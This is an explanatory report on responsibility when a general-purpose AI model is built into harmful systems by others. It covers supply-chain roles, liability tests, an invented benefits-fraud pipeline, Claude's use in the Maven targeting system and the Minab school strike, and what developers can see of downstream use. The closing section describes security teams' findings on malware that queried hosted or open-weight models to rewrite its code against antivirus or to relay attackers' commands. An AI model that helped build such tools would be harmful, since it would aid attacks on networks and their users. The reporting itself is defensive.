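# When a general-purpose AI model becomes part of a harmful system built by others

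## What does it mean for a model to be one part of a harmful system?

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other organisations can build it into many products. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. Their customers use these models to build software that sorts job applications, drafts legal documents or helps an army pick targets, and some of that software harms people. The company that trained the model has then contributed to the harm, though it may never have heard of the product. Lawyers and regulators disagree about what that company is responsible for and what it should have checked before supplying the model. The law has older rules for comparable suppliers, such as the maker of a valve that fails inside another firm's boiler, or the seller of a tool that a buyer uses in a crime. Those rules depend on who did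 what and who knew what, both of which are harder to establish for an AI system than for a boiler.

### The chain from developer to affected person

The *upstream developer* trains the general-purpose model and supplies or releases it. It chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse, and sets the terms of use. A *cloud host* owns the computers the model runs on, and decides who may open an account and what records to keep. The *integrator* builds the model into a larger system. It picks the task, writes the model's instructions, connects the other software and decides which checks to include. The *operator*, perhaps a bank or a police force, runs the finished system and acts on its outputs. It decides whom to use the system on and how far its staff may depart from a recommendation. The *affected person* makes none of these decisions. Reed, Austria and colleagues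 (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call this person the recipient, someone who is affected by the output but did not help produce it. The model is a *component*, a part that one firm supplies for another firm's product.

Texts use different names for these roles. The European Union's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, and it uses "deployer" for the operator. Reed and colleagues use the word for the integrator, so a statement about what deployers owe can refer to either of two quite different firms.

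Describing AI supply as a straight chain is also a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model companies, searched more than 13,000 public documents, and found about 9,700 connected organisations. It describes them as a network because many firms hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to others and runs its own chatbot. A firm that trains a model and also builds the harmful product cannot claim that it only supplied the model. The map leaves out private deals, and contracts with armies and intelligence agencies are probably among the most likely to be missing.

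Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that organisations in a chain need not know of one another or share a plan. Each does its own part, and typically nobody controls the whole. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not the eventual uses, while the firms that use a system know the use but may not know the failures. The affected person usually knows neither, and often has no contract with anyone involved. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cite research on recorded AI incidents which found that the victims are often not the system's users. One of their own examples is a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%.

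### An invented pipeline

Suppose a national benefits agency, the operator, wants to find fraudulent claims. It buys a system from a software firm, the integrator, which uses the upstream developer's model through a cloud company. Each month, 20,000 case files go through five steps.

1. Agency staff upload the files: bank statements, tenancy agreements and letters, some of them bad scans.
2. The integrator's software sends the text of each file to the model, with an instruction to write a short summary and list every payment that the claimant has not explained. The model returns both.
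3. Another program, with no general-purpose model in it, turns the list into a score. It adds points for certain districts and for late forms, and passes on the 400 files with the highest scores.
4. An official looks at the score and the summary for each of the 400, and approves or rejects a suspension.
5. Approval sends an order to the payment system, and the money stops the next day. The claimant can appeal, which takes eleven weeks.

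The model's output enters only at step 2. This kind of software is a *decision-support system*, which gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides.

One claimant's brother is repaying a loan in monthly instalments. A letter on page 31 of her file explains this, but the model's summary omits the letter. Her file scores high, the official approves the suspension, and she cannot pay her rent. The model made a mistake, but the integrator had asked it only for unexplained payments, not for explanations, and her district raised her score. The official had two working days for 400 files, which is less than two and a half minutes each. The agency had chosen to stop payments before an appeal rather than after it. A different choice at any of these points might have kept her payments going.

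The ranking can also concentrate the model's errors in the list the official sees. If the model gets one summary in a hundred wrong, it gets 200 of the 20,000 wrong. Omissions like this one make a file look suspicious, so those files rise in the ranking. If 120 of them reach the official, 30% of the list rests on faulty summaries. A developer who measures the model's 1% error rate would not see that 30%, because it arises only inside the integrator's system.

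Human approval may not help much. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that officials who approve the software's suggestions will stop judging for themselves and rubber-stamp them, and they hold the operator responsible for countering this through training and procedure. No single organisation can easily reconstruct why the model produced a particular output, either. The developer, integrator and agency can each add standing instructions to a model, and *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each sees only its own. Apportioning blame is harder still. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which separate companies provide the data, train the base model, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) and deploy it, before a user does harm with it. Under existing doctrine, a claimant would struggle to prove each company's proportional share of responsibility.

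### Faulty models and harmful systems

In the benefits case, the model fell short of what its buyer could expect, but a model can also do everything its developer promised and still serve a harmful system. If the summaries were flawless but a minister had told the agency to go after one ethnic minority, their accuracy would help officials ruin people faster. Engineers can repair a model that drops letters from files, but an accurate model has no such fault to fix, so the developer's remedies are mostly to choose whom it supplies, for what uses and on what terms.

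Published error rates blur this distinction. If the developer's documentation said that one summary in a hundred would be wrong, the model performed as described, and much of the fault lies in the decision to cut off people's incomes based on its summaries. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue more broadly that testing a model in isolation cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because those harms arise from the combination of model and context. Yet *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which more than 57% of responsible-AI measures were at the level of the model and only 3% at the level of the full system.

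Wang and colleagues also doubt that a court could separate the parts afterwards. They write that once an integrator has fine-tuned a model or built it into an application, nobody can cleanly divide the result into its original components. This argument is persuasive for fine-tuning, which alters the model itself, but less so for the benefits pipeline, where the integrator left the model unchanged. If somebody kept the instruction and the summary, an expert could see exactly what the model contributed.

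The legal standing of the whole system also matters. The benefits system, in its original form, is lawful but fails. Everyone involved wanted correct results, and the dispute is about quality, testing and warnings. With other systems, the dispute is over whether anyone may run them at all. Maven, the US military targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude, raises such questions, and a developer that supplies such a system takes a position on them whether it wants to or not. Other systems are built to do harm. Wang and colleagues mention the cloning of real people's voices for impersonation in automated phone calls. A better model makes a system like this more harmful, and the main questions about the developer's conduct are whether it noticed who the customer was and what it did next.

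### Four routes of supply

How the model reaches the integrator affects all of this, not least because it determines what the developer can see afterwards.

With *direct hosted access*, the model runs on servers the developer controls, and the customer's software sends it text through a programming interface. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2023 that AI services sold this way typically came with standard contracts and few if any checks on customers' identities or intentions.

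A *cloud reseller* offers the same convenience from its own servers. Amazon's Bedrock service copies a developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Data protection*. If a developer requires human review of customers' prompts, Amazon's staff do the reviewing, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

Some customers want the model *installed on a closed network*, cut off from the developer's systems. The US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and the resulting prototypes became the basis of tools on the department's classified networks, as Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

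An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer. The developer cannot recall the copies.

### Four questions about the supplier

A *contribution test* is a legal rule for deciding whether a supplier's input to harm caused by someone else is enough to create a duty or a liability. These tests vary by field of law but rely on similar facts. Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to each actor's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), which draws on the law on component suppliers, lists similar factors, including the parties' relative expertise, the uses a supplier should foresee and the stage at which safety measures cost least. Most of these factors fall under four questions: how much the part contributed, what the supplier knew, whether it tailored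 the part, and whether it could have prevented the harm.

Contribution is a matter of degree. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise* (summarised in the web essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*) distinguishes an essential contribution, without which the wrong would not happen in any similar world, from a potentially essential one, which is necessary on some paths to the wrong but not on others. A general-purpose model will often be potentially essential, because the integrator needs some capable model but could perhaps replace this one with a competitor's within a week. Every developer can argue that its model is replaceable, and if that were a full defence, none of them would have contributed anything. Lepora and Goodin avoid that result by counting a replaceable contribution as a contribution.

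A supplier's knowledge can range from knowing that some customers will do harm to knowing that a particular customer is doing it now. Courts also ask what a supplier should have known, and the outcome depends on how one describes the harm. No developer could foresee the letter on page 31, but any developer could foresee that a summary would omit something important and that an official would rely on it. Wang and colleagues stress that many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee, and note that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people arrange by phone. But *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence and autonomous AI agents, argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because the exact path to the injury was new or obscure.

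*Tailoring* means adapting a product to one customer's use rather than offering it to everyone on the same terms. Under Lepora and Goodin's framework, a researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm is a contributor to later abuses, possibly a blameless one, while consultants who customise and install a biometric database for an oppressive regime are wrongdoers themselves. Tailoring is also evidence of knowledge, since a firm can hardly adapt a model to a task without learning what the task is. Large developers do more than sell a standard product. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of "military-tuned" models.

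The power to prevent harm includes the ability to refuse a customer, restrict a use, issue a warning or cut off access. It depends heavily on how the model is supplied, because a developer can close a hosted account but can do little about a downloaded copy. Some parties also have more of this power than others. In the benefits pipeline, the integrator could have required a page reference for every payment on the list more easily than the developer could have trained the model to avoid every omission. Wang and colleagues still reject an exemption for upstream firms, arguing that these firms control what they release and that many others depend on a small number of them.

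Lepora and Goodin combine several of these considerations in a formula. With R for the contributor's responsibility, B for the badness of the main wrong, C for the size of the contribution and S for the purpose that contributor and wrongdoer share, it runs:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily and knew both that it was contributing and that the act was wrong. Although nobody can measure these quantities, the formula shows that a supplier that shares none of the wrongdoer's aims (S = 0) can still be to blame through the first term. Because R multiplies both terms, complete ignorance brings the total to zero, which would reward a developer for not investigating. The framework limits this by also counting what a contributor should have known. The formula has no separate term for the power to prevent harm, which several legal tests consider.

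### Liability after harm and review before supply

*Liability* arises after a harm, when a court decides who caused it and with what fault, and orders compensation or punishment. A *duty to review before supply* applies even if no harm follows. The supplier must examine a proposed use with the information it has at the time, then refuse, change the product, set conditions or go ahead. States already have a duty of this sort when they adopt new weapons. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible responses to harm in an AI supply chain into halting it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Liability mainly serves compensation, and prevents harm only to the extent that the threat of a lawsuit makes firms careful. In the benefits case, for example, the claimant might win damages two years after losing her home.

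Liability and duties to monitor also interfere with each other. Reed and colleagues observe that when a firm has a duty to monitor, there is documented evidence that it knew about a problem, not just a question of whether it should have known. A developer that faces liability but has no duty to review therefore has some reason not to look for problems. Mozilla (2025) proposes that firms along the chain share liability where a claimant can show fault, with an eased burden of proof and better access to evidence. It also urges lawmakers to work out how liability will interact with rules that apply before harm occurs. If a court can treat the failure to review as the fault, a developer is no longer safer for not having looked.

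Before a general release, the developer can test a model for errors and dangerous abilities, but it cannot list what thousands of integrators will build, so these tests don't review how the model will be used. When the customer is known, the developer can ask about the use before signing a contract. In the benefits case, asking what happens to a claimant when a summary is wrong would have revealed, months before the first file was processed, that payments stop before the appeal.

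## What happened when Claude was built into a military targeting system?

Claude supplied the language-model functions of the US military's Maven Smart System. Anthropic developed the model, the data company Palantir integrated it into Maven, and the Pentagon operated the system. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The military was using Maven to plan strikes that day, but no public evidence establishes whether Claude had any part in the school strike. The case is nonetheless the best documented of its kind, because Anthropic and the Pentagon were already disputing their contract, and the lawsuits that followed revealed what Anthropic could see and control.

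### What Maven does, and where Claude sat in it

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The fullest public description of the resulting system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The paper draws on unpublished Palantir documents, public demonstrations and a book by Katrina Manson.

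Maven combines many streams of intelligence on a single map. In 2024, the version used by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Planning a strike goes roughly as follows.

1. Computer-vision models, trained to recognise particular kinds of object, search satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target.
2. Analysts check the labels.
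3. A user selects a target, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, taking account of time, distance and fuel.
4. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effects.

Fast targeting does not require a language model. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, where that cell had more than 2,000. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic only in November 2024, so a good deal of Maven's speed came from software other than Claude.

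Maven's users get access to language models through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. It lets them ask questions about uploaded documents in ordinary English, set up assistants for particular jobs and build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. The models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. An unnamed official at the same agency credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. They also have clerical uses, such as searching the rules on which intelligence the US may share with allies.

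Claude's contribution to a given strike could therefore range from nothing to a proposal about what to attack. CSIS reports that Claude had powered all of Maven's language-model functions up to that point, because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. It is not publicly known which of those functions officers used to plan the first day's strikes on Iran.

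### The strike on Minab

Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood inside the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had been part of the base before it was fenced off and converted into a school, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Satellite images showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, so the school was one of several buildings hit. Teachers had just begun sending the children home because war had broken out, and many parents had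 not yet arrived. A surviving teacher recalled that the second missile came less than a minute after the first.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and recorded at least 95 wounded. Iranian officials first gave a total of 168, which the prosecutor of Minab County lowered in April to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Some press figures are higher, including at least 175 in Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) in March and more than 170 from Klare in May. The Airwars and revised Iranian figures deserve more weight because both rest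 on lists of named victims, and Airwars checked the prosecutor's list against independent sources.

### What is known about the cause

Most accounts of the strike start with outdated data. In March Turse reported an early Pentagon finding that a US "targeting error" had caused the strike. Two sources told Reuters that outdated targeting data might be to blame, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The school was not hard to find, since it had a website and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who had only the old information, and did not compare recent images with earlier ones, would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

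In June, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry who said that a US intelligence analyst had noticed in 2019 that a site listed as a naval facility was in fact a primary school. The analyst recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the official database the military uses to plan strikes, so the correction never reached the commanders. Some later reports describe ignored warnings, but on Bloomberg's account this one was lost, and more careful commanders might not have caught the error.

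Accounts of AI's role conflict more. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an account that clears language models specifically. That account blames a database entry that nobody had updated for years and a fast, software-driven process that left too little human review. In September, a Bloomberg investigation, citing officials involved in the unreleased review, listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

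These accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. If the official database listed the school as a naval facility, any software that relied on the database would treat it as one, and people in a hurry might trust the software. But the claim that Maven recommended the target does not identify which part of the system produced the recommendation, which could have been a database search, a ranking algorithm or an assistant running on Claude. Even if it came from Claude, the model might only have repeated a false record it was given. Simulated targeting tests can show how a model tends to handle an outdated record, but they cannot establish what happened on 28 February.

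Logs of the model's inputs and outputs might show what it contributed, as in the benefits example, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has such logs for Minab. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson, asked about a different strike, said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. If the same is true of Minab, even the operator cannot say what the model contributed.

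The Pentagon had still not published the findings of its investigation into the strike on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). It opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, and Bloomberg's sources said the investigation finished in April. The military had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

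### What Anthropic and Palantir answered

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude had played. He also said that the use of Claude did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026).

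The court record supports the first statement. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic only provides the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot view the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

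Amodei's second point follows from the wording of the policy, which prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" but not helping a person choose a target. Under that wording, however, a strike complies if somebody approved it, however little that person checked. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's platform can automate nearly everything around the approval. A person accepts the target, and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, planning time per strike has fallen from about four hours of work to about 14 seconds. Sankar was describing planning, and others may vet each target separately, but a planner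 working at that speed has no time to notice that a naval facility has a playground.

Palantir places responsibility with the military. Its executive Louis Mosley told the BBC "That's not our role" and said that the organisations that use the system remain accountable, according to Dataconomy. The company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Palantir's Shyam Sankar called targeting a process and denied that AI picks the targets (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

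Anthropic has better grounds for such answers than Palantir, because it could not see the work. Palantir designed the screens and the order of the steps, and it adapted the whole system to military targeting, so it can hardly claim that it didn't know how the system would be used. It has to argue that the military alone is responsible because the military makes the decisions.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

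Anthropic had given the military more freedom than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Two prohibitions remained, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, and awarded it the July 2025 contract.

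In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake would cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. This second argument is central to the disagreement, because a promise to follow the law gives little protection against uses the law doesn't yet address.

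The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, defends a version of this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty for commanders if it reserves control over lawful uses. This uncertainty is a real problem, because an officer in the middle of an operation cannot easily stop to work out whether a planned use counts as "mass" surveillance. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

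OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon agreement as Anthropic's talks collapsed, says that operational decisions belong to the government. Amodei had said much the same on 26 February, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The companies disagreed about whether agreeing in advance to ban a category of use counts as making a military decision.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The bombing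 of Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running in Maven.

### Two courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. The company had to sue twice because each statute has its own route to court, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

In California, the court temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The Pentagon at first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but by the time of the ruling it had largely dropped that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.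 Lin also noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, so the ruling did not make the military accept Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic lost in Washington, where the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, ruling under a 2018 procurement-security law, refused to suspend the exclusion in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Judge Henderson dissented. In her view, the law deals with suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it, and its history concerns hostile states rather than a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Because the statutes differ,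 the California ruling did not undo this exclusion.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

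The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that it had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. "It's already been replaced," Sankar said on 11 October, naming models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

### How much the contract controlled

The strike at Minab would not have breached Anthropic's terms even if Claude had been central to it. If an analyst had asked Claude to summarise what the military knew about the compound, and Claude had called the school a naval building because the record did, this would still not have been autonomous warfare, because an officer approved the target. Nor was anyone surveilling Americans. The terms excluded those two kinds of use and left the quality of every other use to the customer. A clause aimed at this sort of error might have required someone to compare each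 target record with recent imagery, or to report serious errors to the developer. The Pentagon would presumably have objected even more strongly to such a clause, because it would have affected how the military ran its daily operations. Such requirements are also closer to a state's own weapons review than to a software licence.

The two bans were also hard to enforce. The California court described them as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing and no direct way of monitoring. It is unknown whether the Pentagon ever broke them. Anthropic could still refuse new terms, and for some months that gave it leverage. Michael admitted that the military had been "single-threaded" on one AI supplier and that bringing another onto classified networks took a lot of work. Replacing Claude took about seven months. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so the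 next one to refuse will have less leverage. Constantin notes that a presidential memo in June also barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves.

This case is a limited guide to disputes with other customers, because the Pentagon could threaten to compel supply and to cut a company off from its other clients. A benefits agency or a bank could do neither, so a developer that refused one of them would mostly risk losing a sale. Both courts were deciding how far the government may go in excluding a supplier, and did not have to consider what Anthropic might owe to people harmed by Maven's users. A court hearing a claim from a family in Minab would start from different law.

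The litigation suggests that asking how a model is being used can count against its developer. During an earlier operation, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the use of Anthropic's technology. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or reliability, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael's memo still listed the question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk.

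## What can a developer see of the systems built on its model?

Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike, which is an extreme case of a common situation. An upstream developer usually knows who pays it and can often read the text that customers send to its model, at least for a while. It rarely sees what the customer's software does with the answers or whom the finished system affects. The developer sees nothing at all when its model is supplied through some routes.

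### What reaches the developer

With direct hosted access, every request includes a key that identifies the customer's account. The developer can connect that account to a name, a payment method and a record of usage. The request contains the customer's standing instructions, the material to work on and any earlier part of the conversation. It may also list *tools*, which are functions in the customer's software that the model can call, such as searching a database or sending an email. The customer's software carries out each of these *tool calls* and usually returns the result in the next request, so the developer's servers receive that too.

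The developer may not keep what it receives. Under a *zero data retention* agreement, the supplier stores no copy of a customer's prompts and outputs, although safety software still checks them as they pass through. Anthropic makes exceptions to meet legal obligations and combat misuse, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that score text for signs of prohibited use. It may therefore know that a request looked like an attempt to write malicious software but be unable to go back and read the request.

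| Route of supply | Identity and payment | Volume of use | Prompts, outputs and tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hosted access | Yes | Yes | Yes, for as long as the developer keeps them |
| Direct hosted access with zero data retention | Yes | Yes | Automated checks only; the developer keeps the results |
| Cloud reseller | Mainly with the cloud company | What the cloud company reports | Usually stay with the cloud company |
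| Closed network | The contracting party only | Little, unless the customer reports it | Nothing |
| Open-weight model | Nothing, unless downloaders must register | Download counts at most | Nothing |

A customer's row can depend on the details of its contract. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes two ways of using Claude through Amazon. With "Claude Platform on AWS", Anthropic handles the stored data as it would for a direct customer. Amazon Bedrock offers the same models, but the data stays with Amazon and Anthropic doesn't receive the text.

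The developer of an open-weight model can see the least. A download count does not show whether a student deleted the file the next day or a company is serving a million people with it, and downloaders can pass copies on. If another firm hosts the model, that firm may see prompts, but it has no general reason to share them with the developer. A harmful output also does not lead back to its source. Hopkins and colleagues note that outputs lack features that identify the model provider, and that watermarking, which would add such features, remains an open problem.

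### Why prompts show a task and seldom the system

If the integrator in the benefits case used direct hosted access, the developer could read all 20,000 monthly requests for summaries and lists of unexplained payments. It could work out from these that the customer handled benefit claims, and it could tell from the monthly burst of traffic that the work was automated. It could not see the scoring program, the official's hurried approval or the rule that payments stop before an appeal.

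A legal aid charity might send the same instruction to find out which payments a client should be ready to explain in an interview with the agency. The prompts and outputs would match, even though one system cut people's incomes and the other protected them. Even a reviewer who read every prompt would have to ask the customer how the outputs were used.

A developer can see more of a system built around tool calls. Suppose the integrator replaced the pipeline with an *agent*, a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, and gave it a tool for suspending payments. The tool's description would appear in the requests, and the developer could see the model using it. So an integrator that gives the model more power also tends to show the developer more of the system. But the developer might not recognize the tool's purpose if it were named "update record", and still would not see how people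 decide to handle appeals.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term *accountability horizon* for the point along a supply chain past which an organisation can no longer see who is involved or what they are doing. Every organisation has its own horizon, and it applies in both directions along the chain. The developer may see the integrator but not the agency, and the agency may know the integrator without knowing whose model the integrator uses. This matters because anyone who wants to hold an organisation to account must first find it and learn what it did, and a claimant who lost her payments may see only the agency.

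How much a developer can see depends partly on its own choices. It can require its customers to name their own customers, or it can sell through a reseller and never ask who the end customers are. An Anthropic executive tried to learn more than the company could see for itself by asking a software vendor how an earlier military operation had used Anthropic's technology.

### Mapping the chain from outside

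Researchers can use public documents to map some of what a developer cannot see. For each of 36 starting companies, Cen and colleagues used software to search Google month by month, from November 2022 onwards, for news of partnerships, investments, licences and similar deals. They then used a language model to process each page twice and record pairs of organisations, the kind of relationship between them, its direction and whether it was proposed, established or over.

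This produced 100,079 recorded relationships. Many were duplicates or of no use for tracing supply, so the researchers removed individual people, competitors, relationships that had ended and organisations that appeared fewer than three times. They also merged variants of the same name, which left 37,472 links among 4,520 organisations. A customer can quickly move out of a developer's direct view. In one chain in the data, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

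The researchers compared 50 randomly chosen records with their sources. Forty-five were right in every field they checked, four had sources that they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. This suggests that the recorded links are mostly accurate, but it does not measure how many links the search missed. It probably missed many, because it was in English, ran as if from San Francisco, and started from the model companies. As a result, the map shows more links around those companies and fewer around the operators, where people come to harm.

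The map also records organisations and deals rather than tasks. A developer could use it to discover that one of its resellers supplies a police contractor, which might be reason enough to ask questions, but the map would not show what the contractor had built.

### How developers and security teams have found harmful systems

Requests that each look harmless can together cause harm, so the published detections tend to rely on evidence other than a single alarming prompt.

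OpenAI discovered one surveillance tool, apparently built on another company's model, only because the tool's makers also used ChatGPT. OpenAI's February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a group of accounts, apparently run from China, that used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code and write sales material for it. The tool was meant to scan social media for posts about Chinese politics and calls to protest. Its makers claimed to send reports to the Chinese authorities, which OpenAI could not confirm. The code suggested that the tool ran on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI banned the accounts, which ended the group's help from ChatGPT, but neither company could switch off the group's copy of Llama, and Meta could not see the prompts sent to it.

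Google's threat analysts have several times started their investigations with the malicious program itself. In November 2025 they described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that requested new versions of its own code from Gemini, Google's hosted model, to avoid antivirus software. The analysts had samples of the program, which showed which service it contacted. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with it, and saw no sign that it could yet break into a network. The same report covered PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian state hackers used against Ukraine. It got its commands from a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, hosted by the company Hugging Face. Ukraine's computer emergency team had already described PROMPTSTEAL in July 2025, after malicious emails reached government offices. In February 2026 Google reported another program, HONESTCUE, that requested code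 from Gemini and ran it in the computer's memory.

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders were investigating a break-in from the victim's side when they found a hidden program that used one of OpenAI's developer services to collect the attackers' orders and return the results. Microsoft published the case that November under the name SesameOp. It also alerted OpenAI, which disabled the account and its key. The attackers had barely used OpenAI's models, so a search for harmful prompts would have found little.

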